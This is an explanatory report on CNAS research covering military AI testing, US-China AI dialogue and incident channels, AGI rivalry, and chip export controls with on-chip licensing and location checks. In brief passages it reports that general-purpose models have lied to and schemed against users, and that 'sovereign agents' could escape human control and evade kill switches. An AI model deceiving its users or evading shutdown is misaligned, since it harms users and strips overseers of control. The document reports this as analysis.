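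Some of Wallin's advice would make testing faster, such as adapting safety rules that were written for crewed aircraft and ships and may be needlessly strict for uncrewed ones. The Navy trial in which a drone boat threw a support boat's captain into the water is a reason to adapt them carefully. Wallin's follow-up, which CNAS (2025) announced in May, looks at autonomous systems from different vendors that have to operate side by side. These systems need their coordination programmed in advance, whereas human pilots can fall back on intuition and radio calls.

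The Pentagon has done something close to what Horowitz and Scharre proposed on transparency. In 2025 it published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, which anyone can read, including rivals. The guidebook came out a month before Wallin's report, so that report cannot have prompted it.

Programs may not have time to follow the guidance. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, spoke at the launch of *Safe and Effective*. He warned that a rush to field AI before China would expose faults in battle, where "the adversary always gets a vote", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

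Agentic AI, which carries out long tasks with little supervision, is harder to test. In a later CNAS piece on nuclear operations, Shanahan observed that giving such a system a goal is much easier than specifying everything the goal leaves out. The ship captain's order to defend a claim without starting a war poses the same problem. An April 2026 article by the center in Foreign Policy added that general-purpose models are vulnerable to hacking and have lied to and schemed against their own users. It also mentioned the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, partly over autonomous weapons, a sign that limits on military AI are disputed within the United States.

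### The 2026 AI channel

By 2023, the discussion of confidence-building measures had expanded to include civilian models. That year OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, including Michael Depp of CNAS, wrote the proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed crisis hotlines, incident-report sharing, published descriptions of models, watermarks on AI-generated content, joint exercises and shared evaluations. Many of these measures depended on companies, whereas Horowitz and Scharre had written about military uses of AI.

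In May 2026, shortly before Trump met Xi in Beijing, Stokes and Remler argued for military talks. They wanted the two leaders to reaffirm the Lima pledge and have experts work out what it requires. They also wanted the talks to cover conventional weapons, including what should happen if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target or one country's drone ship hits another's. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) noted that earlier dialogues had failed but thought this one could go differently.

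The leaders discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). This led to an agreement four months later, at a three-day summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue. Both promised another exchange in the autumn and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

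According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight. The planned channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents. It is closer to the 2023 workshop's hotline than to an incidents agreement for drones, and the sentences announcing it do not mention weapons. The military crisis line would be a more natural choice for an incident such as a collision between patrol boats at a disputed reef.

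The channel also lacks the details that made the 1972 naval agreement work, such as notice periods and a yearly meeting. A week after Bessent's speech and before the next exchange, public statements did not specify who would staff the AI channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety. Trump's opposition to global rules does not rule out a direct line between Washington and Beijing. But new American chip controls were already one of the strains on the détente, according to CNA's *Warm embrace,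 fragile truce* (2026).

### Talking to Beijing while preparing to stop it

*Superpowers and AGI*, which Stokes published a month before the Washington summit, examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks, would change the rivalry. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already here and does not predict a date. Stokes doubts that building AGI first would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth or power at a reasonable cost.

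The report names five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects

Loss of control is the best reason for Beijing and Washington to talk because, unlike the economic and military mechanisms, it could hurt the country that wins the race.

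The report then divides the rivalry into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. The second phase looks the most dangerous, because the state that is behind may think it has a last chance to act. Stokes warns that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or unseen, and that a government deciding whether to intervene would then be guessing.

CNAS recommends putting AGI on the agenda of talks with China. It also recommends running a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. Stokes wants officials to study options that include strikes on Chinese data centers, even before China has AGI, though he accepts that these could lead to a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight,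 called striking data centers over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

Stokes argues that policymakers must manage the tension between rivalry and coordination because they cannot resolve it by choosing one. Washington and Moscow did so when they kept a hotline open while planning for nuclear war with each other. An exercise might well convince officials that strikes would fail. But planning for strikes could undermine a channel for reporting AI incidents. If a Chinese laboratory briefly lost control of a powerful model, reporting it would show Washington how far the laboratory had got. If Beijing believes that reaching the cusp could bring sabotage or missiles, it has good reason to conceal the accidents the channel exists to report.

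### How much confidence-building measures can do

Some critics doubt that Beijing and Washington share enough interests for talks to be worth much. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects no good faith from China on AI safety and would pair a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. Stokes and Remler concede that China's record is poor, citing its compliance with a 2015 cybersecurity agreement, but argue that diplomacy is also a way to deliver warnings. They consider military AI the most tractable subject because neither side wants an accidental war. They add that if China walks out of talks, Washington will look more responsible than Beijing. That would help America's reputation but would not prevent an accident such as a collision at sea.

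Verification is harder. Horowitz accepts that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is, and expects an incidents agreement to work best in peacetime, when states have some incentive to give notice. He also repeats the 2021 worry that safety advice can improve a rival's weapons, a risk that is hard to avoid with a technology as general as AI. He would like a modern version of the permissive action link, but admits that how it could work "remains unclear from a technical perspective".

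His 2026 article gives a different reason for persisting, based on how trust in a technology changes. He expects trust in a new military technology to pass through three periods. At first, people trust it more than it deserves. After disappointments they trust it too little, as Union generals did with repeating rifles in the American Civil War. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. The early period is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people given a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag, and followed its bad advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

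Horowitz's main remedy is training, and dialogue between militaries might help by spreading knowledge of how these systems fail. He is also fairly optimistic about institutions, arguing that "militaries want their systems to work" and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. However, the desire for a working aircraft did not stop the Osprey program from skipping most of the relevant tests.

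The larger limit on confidence-building measures comes from the theory Horowitz and his co-authors set out in 2019. If insecure nuclear states are the most tempted to automate, they are also the least likely to sign a promise of human control. Horowitz suggests this could apply to North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan. He adds that autocrats who distrust their own officers may want fewer people between themselves and a launch. In a footnote, he says larger arsenals could make states less inclined toward the riskier uses of AI, which would be awkward for arms control.

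## Chips, computing power and advanced AI, 2022 to 2026

A rival's chips are much easier to track than the autonomy of its drones, because somebody has to manufacture, ship and install each chip. Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, comes mainly from specialized chips in data centers. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A government with influence over those few firms can affect who is able to build powerful AI, an approach called compute governance.

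In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. ChatGPT appeared the next month and brought AI policy far more attention. CNAS had already announced a multi-year project on AI safety and stability on August 17, describing it in terms of military competition and systems that fail unexpectedly (CNAS, 2022). The project, now called AI Security and Stability, has five lines of work, including compute governance. CNAS says the aim of its compute work is to "preserve U.S. advantage and leverage" over computing hardware, which is a different goal from keeping relations with rivals stable.

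### Who paid for the work

The main known funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker concerned about advanced AI. Its early grants were small: it recommended $24,350 for planning possible AI governance projects and $116,744 for Scharre's work on AI and security. Another $101,187 went to a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts on confidence-building measures for military AI. Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* dates that grant to September 2021.

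The grants then became much larger. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists $5,149,398 over three years, awarded in July 2022. (Open Philanthropy earlier gave the amount as $4,816,710; it changed in April 2024.) A second three-year grant, of $8,324,325, followed. These two grants account for 98 percent of the roughly $13.7 million awarded across all five.

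The grant dates are limited evidence of the funder's influence. The working-group grant came eight months after the January 2021 report, so it cannot have paid for that report's ideas. The first large grant came a month before the new project began, and CNAS credits Coefficient Giving with making the project possible. This suggests that the money paid for the expansion and gives CNAS a reason to keep studying the risks the funder cares about. The dates don't show whether it changed anyone's conclusions. CNAS has also published people who are skeptical of the funder's main worry. A July 2025 commentary in The Center Square (2025) argued that talk of AGI was crowding out practical plans for adopting AI, and a December commentary in The Dispatch (2025) said nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

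### Leverage, and how to avoid wasting it

In a 2023 article, *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China*, Scharre called the ability to deny China advanced chips a powerful advantage "whose value is growing exponentially". The growth is exponential because chip performance improves exponentially. If the best chip doubles in speed every two years, then after six years a country stuck with today's chips will need eight of them, and the electricity to run them, to match one new chip.

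But a threat to cut off supply only works while China still depends on that supply. If the United States decouples completely, China has a strong reason to build its own industry, and Washington uses up all its leverage at once.

Others at the center have since questioned how far the United States can make China dependent on its technology. Janet Egan, a senior fellow, argued in one commentary that selling chips to China will not trap it inside the American technology ecosystem. She and Lennart Heim proposed that the United States rent chips to China instead of selling them. The United States could end a rental, but it could not recover a chip once it was in a Chinese data center.

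### How a chip could enforce a rule

In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers propose a way to control chips after they are sold. They wrote the paper in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (CNAS, 2024). They think export controls work poorly on their own. Broad controls cost American firms sales and push foreign buyers toward supply chains without American parts, and smugglers get around them anyway. Their alternative is on-chip governance, which means building security features into the chip so that rules about its use can be checked or enforced there.

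Much of the technology already exists. An iPhone's hardware blocks unauthorized apps. Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and some multiplayer games use a security chip to catch cheats. AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia all sell chips with many of the necessary features.

The report proposes two uses for them. The first is verification, which lets others check a chip user's claims about what the chip is doing. This relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor that the machine's owner cannot tamper with. For example, a company might claim that a training run stayed below some limit. The sealed part records how much computation took place and signs the record with a secret key. An inspector who checks the signature learns the total without learning anything about the company's data or model. The proposal was made with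 President Biden's October 2023 executive order in mind, which required developers to report large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the same method could support an international agreement.

The second is an operating license. A security module on the chip checks that its software is valid and up to date and that it holds a current license key from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either check fails, the module stops the chip from working. Suppose a data center buys 1,000 chips with 90-day licenses, and an audit finds that 200 are missing. The manufacturer declines to renew those 200, and they stop working within 90 days. Shorter licenses would cut off smugglers sooner but leave honest customers more exposed if the manufacturer's renewal system broke down.

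These mechanisms have to withstand attack by people who physically hold the chip, which most commercial security features are not designed to do. The report distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A covert attacker wants to avoid getting caught, so it may be enough to make chips tamper-evident, meaning that any interference leaves a permanent mark an inspector can find. This does not work against a government that refuses to let inspectors in, so the chip then has to be tamper-proof, which is much harder to achieve.

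Aarne and his co-authors therefore suggest starting with a software update that puts simple licenses on chips going to places with a high risk of diversion, then hardening later generations of chips. They estimate that leading firms could close the gaps in 18 months to four years, which would be between July 2025 and January 2028, counting from January 2024.

They ask the White House to set up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to get these features into every export-controlled data center chip. NIST would also help fund outside research, for example on tamper-proof casings, and the government would pay hackers to look for flaws. The State and Commerce Departments would bring in the allies that matter most to the supply chain, especially Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

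The most original request is for "advance export market commitments". The Commerce Department would promise chip firms better access to foreign markets, possibly including lower-risk customers in China, if they built specified security features into their chips. Export controls have cost these firms so much revenue that the promise could motivate them without any public spending. The weakness is that firms would be rewarded with permission to sell to riskier customers than before, so if the security features could be broken, more chips would reach the wrong hands than if the features had never been built.

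### Smuggling and a test of location

In December 2024 the center returned to these features, also called hardware-enabled mechanisms, in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*. Their obvious first use was against smuggling. A CNAS report by Erich Grunewald and Fist in 2025 estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the estimate rests on press reports and other partial evidence. The top of the range is more than ten times the bottom, so the estimate is much stronger evidence that smuggling is a serious problem than it is for any particular number.

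Timing a chip's reply to a trusted server can show roughly where the chip is, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. For example, a server in Singapore sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number. In that time a signal can travel at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of Singapore. It cannot be in mainland China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. The owner cannot prepare the answer in advance because the number is random, and another computer in Singapore cannot answer for the chip without the key.

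A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby. A slow reply is less conclusive, because a congested network could make a chip in Kuala Lumpur fail the test, as one in Beijing would. The circle around Singapore includes parts of several countries, so the check is better at ruling out locations than at pinpointing one. A smuggler can also keep the chip offline, which is a reason to combine the check with a license that expires.

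### Objections to controlling chips

The location check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, however sound the arithmetic. An attacker could put the key in an ordinary computer in Singapore and have that computer answer while the chip runs in Shenzhen. CNAS recommends relying on these features first where the stakes are low, and trusting them in China only after much more testing. That is sensible, but it means the mechanism will for some time be least reliable in China, where Washington most wants to use it.

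On privacy, the report rejects secret monitoring and "back doors", and verification can reveal a total without revealing the data behind it. But the report's wider scheme is more intrusive, because it also requires a way to track who owns data center chips and, in some cases, inspections.

Foreign buyers have a more basic complaint, which is that an operating license lets someone else cut them off, however well it protects their privacy. A CNAS commentary in Lawfare (2026) observed that many countries are already hedging against the chance that Washington will restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. After the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main international worry was an American "kill switch", according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*.

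The center's July 2025 report on global compute listed allies' interest in non-American computing among the threats to the US lead. CNAS (2025) recommended making American AI more attractive by giving partners useful applications, so that they feel less need for frontier computing of their own. That might reassure a government that mainly wants good software, but one that fears being cut off would still depend on Washington.

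The objection closest to the center's original subject is that denying China chips worsens the rivalry that confidence-building measures are meant to calm. This would be a security dilemma, in which Washington withholds chips to protect itself and Beijing sees an attempt to hold China back. Beijing has announced draft export controls of its own, which CNAS interprets as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

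*Secure, Governable Chips* gives two replies. Controls built into chips could target particular users instead of a whole country. They could also provide the verification that military agreements lack, by letting each side prove what its data centers were doing. The second reply is more interesting, but it depends on Beijing trusting a security module designed in America, and Chinese-made chips would not contain one. For now, the first use anyone in Washington has in mind is enforcement against China.

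### What Washington has adopted

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, comes closest to the CNAS proposal. As drafted, it would require a way to track advanced chips through facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing. If Foster is right, the argument that tracking can't be built is weaker, though a determined smuggler may still be able to fool a working tracker.

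By early December 2026 the Senate had still not passed chip legislation. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, was urging colleagues to include his export-control bill in the annual defense bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). IANS cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36 percent opposed them.

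The executive branch acted first, on the separate problem of remote access. Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could still rent time on them in other countries. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, gives the example of Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore that is suspected of selling such access. A location check would not detect this, because the chips are in a permitted location.

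A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close the gap. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. It requires a supplier to get a license before sending advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, which dates from 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s would reach the threshold.

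Networked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the license requirement by splitting a large cluster between connected buildings. Centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It formally removes most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a tiered worldwide licensing system.

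The rule relies on what suppliers know about their customers and needs no new hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed to supplement this kind of enforcement. The rule also conflicts with Egan and Heim's proposal, which treated renting as the controllable alternative to selling, because large-scale renting now needs a license too. The government could reconcile the two by licensing rentals it can monitor.

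That same month, Emily Kilcrease and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS called the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose resignation has since been reversed, a wake-up call for lawmakers. Richard Fontaine, who runs the center, also published a ten-item national security agenda for the new Congress and warned that stalemate was a real prospect. Chips may be an exception, since Banks described the Senate's December hearing with Huang as the most bipartisan he had ever taken part in.

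### From chips to advanced AI

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, which the center released on November 20, 2025, considers what Washington should do about dangerous AI models built in the United States. Controls on compute can slow a rival but do not address this problem. A few private companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the government may struggle even to recognize a new risk. CNAS framed the problem as how to get better at identifying, understanding and responding to such risks without losing the American lead in innovation. A month later CNAS (2025) announced three new hires for its AI work, including Remler, who had led AI policy in the State Department's technology office.

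In 2026 the center shifted its focus further toward AGI. Scharre's *The AGI Moment* came out on September 21, less than a month after *Superpowers and AGI*. He writes that the age of AI has arrived but that what this means "is not yet clear", which is quite different from his 2021 comparison of AI to electricity.

CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*, published at the end of October 2026, warns that AI agents that can sustain themselves outside human control could lead to an irreversible loss of control. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) describes the danger as agents that never stop. No government would be responsible for such agents, although hotlines and incident agreements rely on a government being responsible for each machine.

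On November 10 the center launched an AI Policy Lab to deepen this research and bring in more experts. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, called it "a major expansion" of the center's work on AI and national security.
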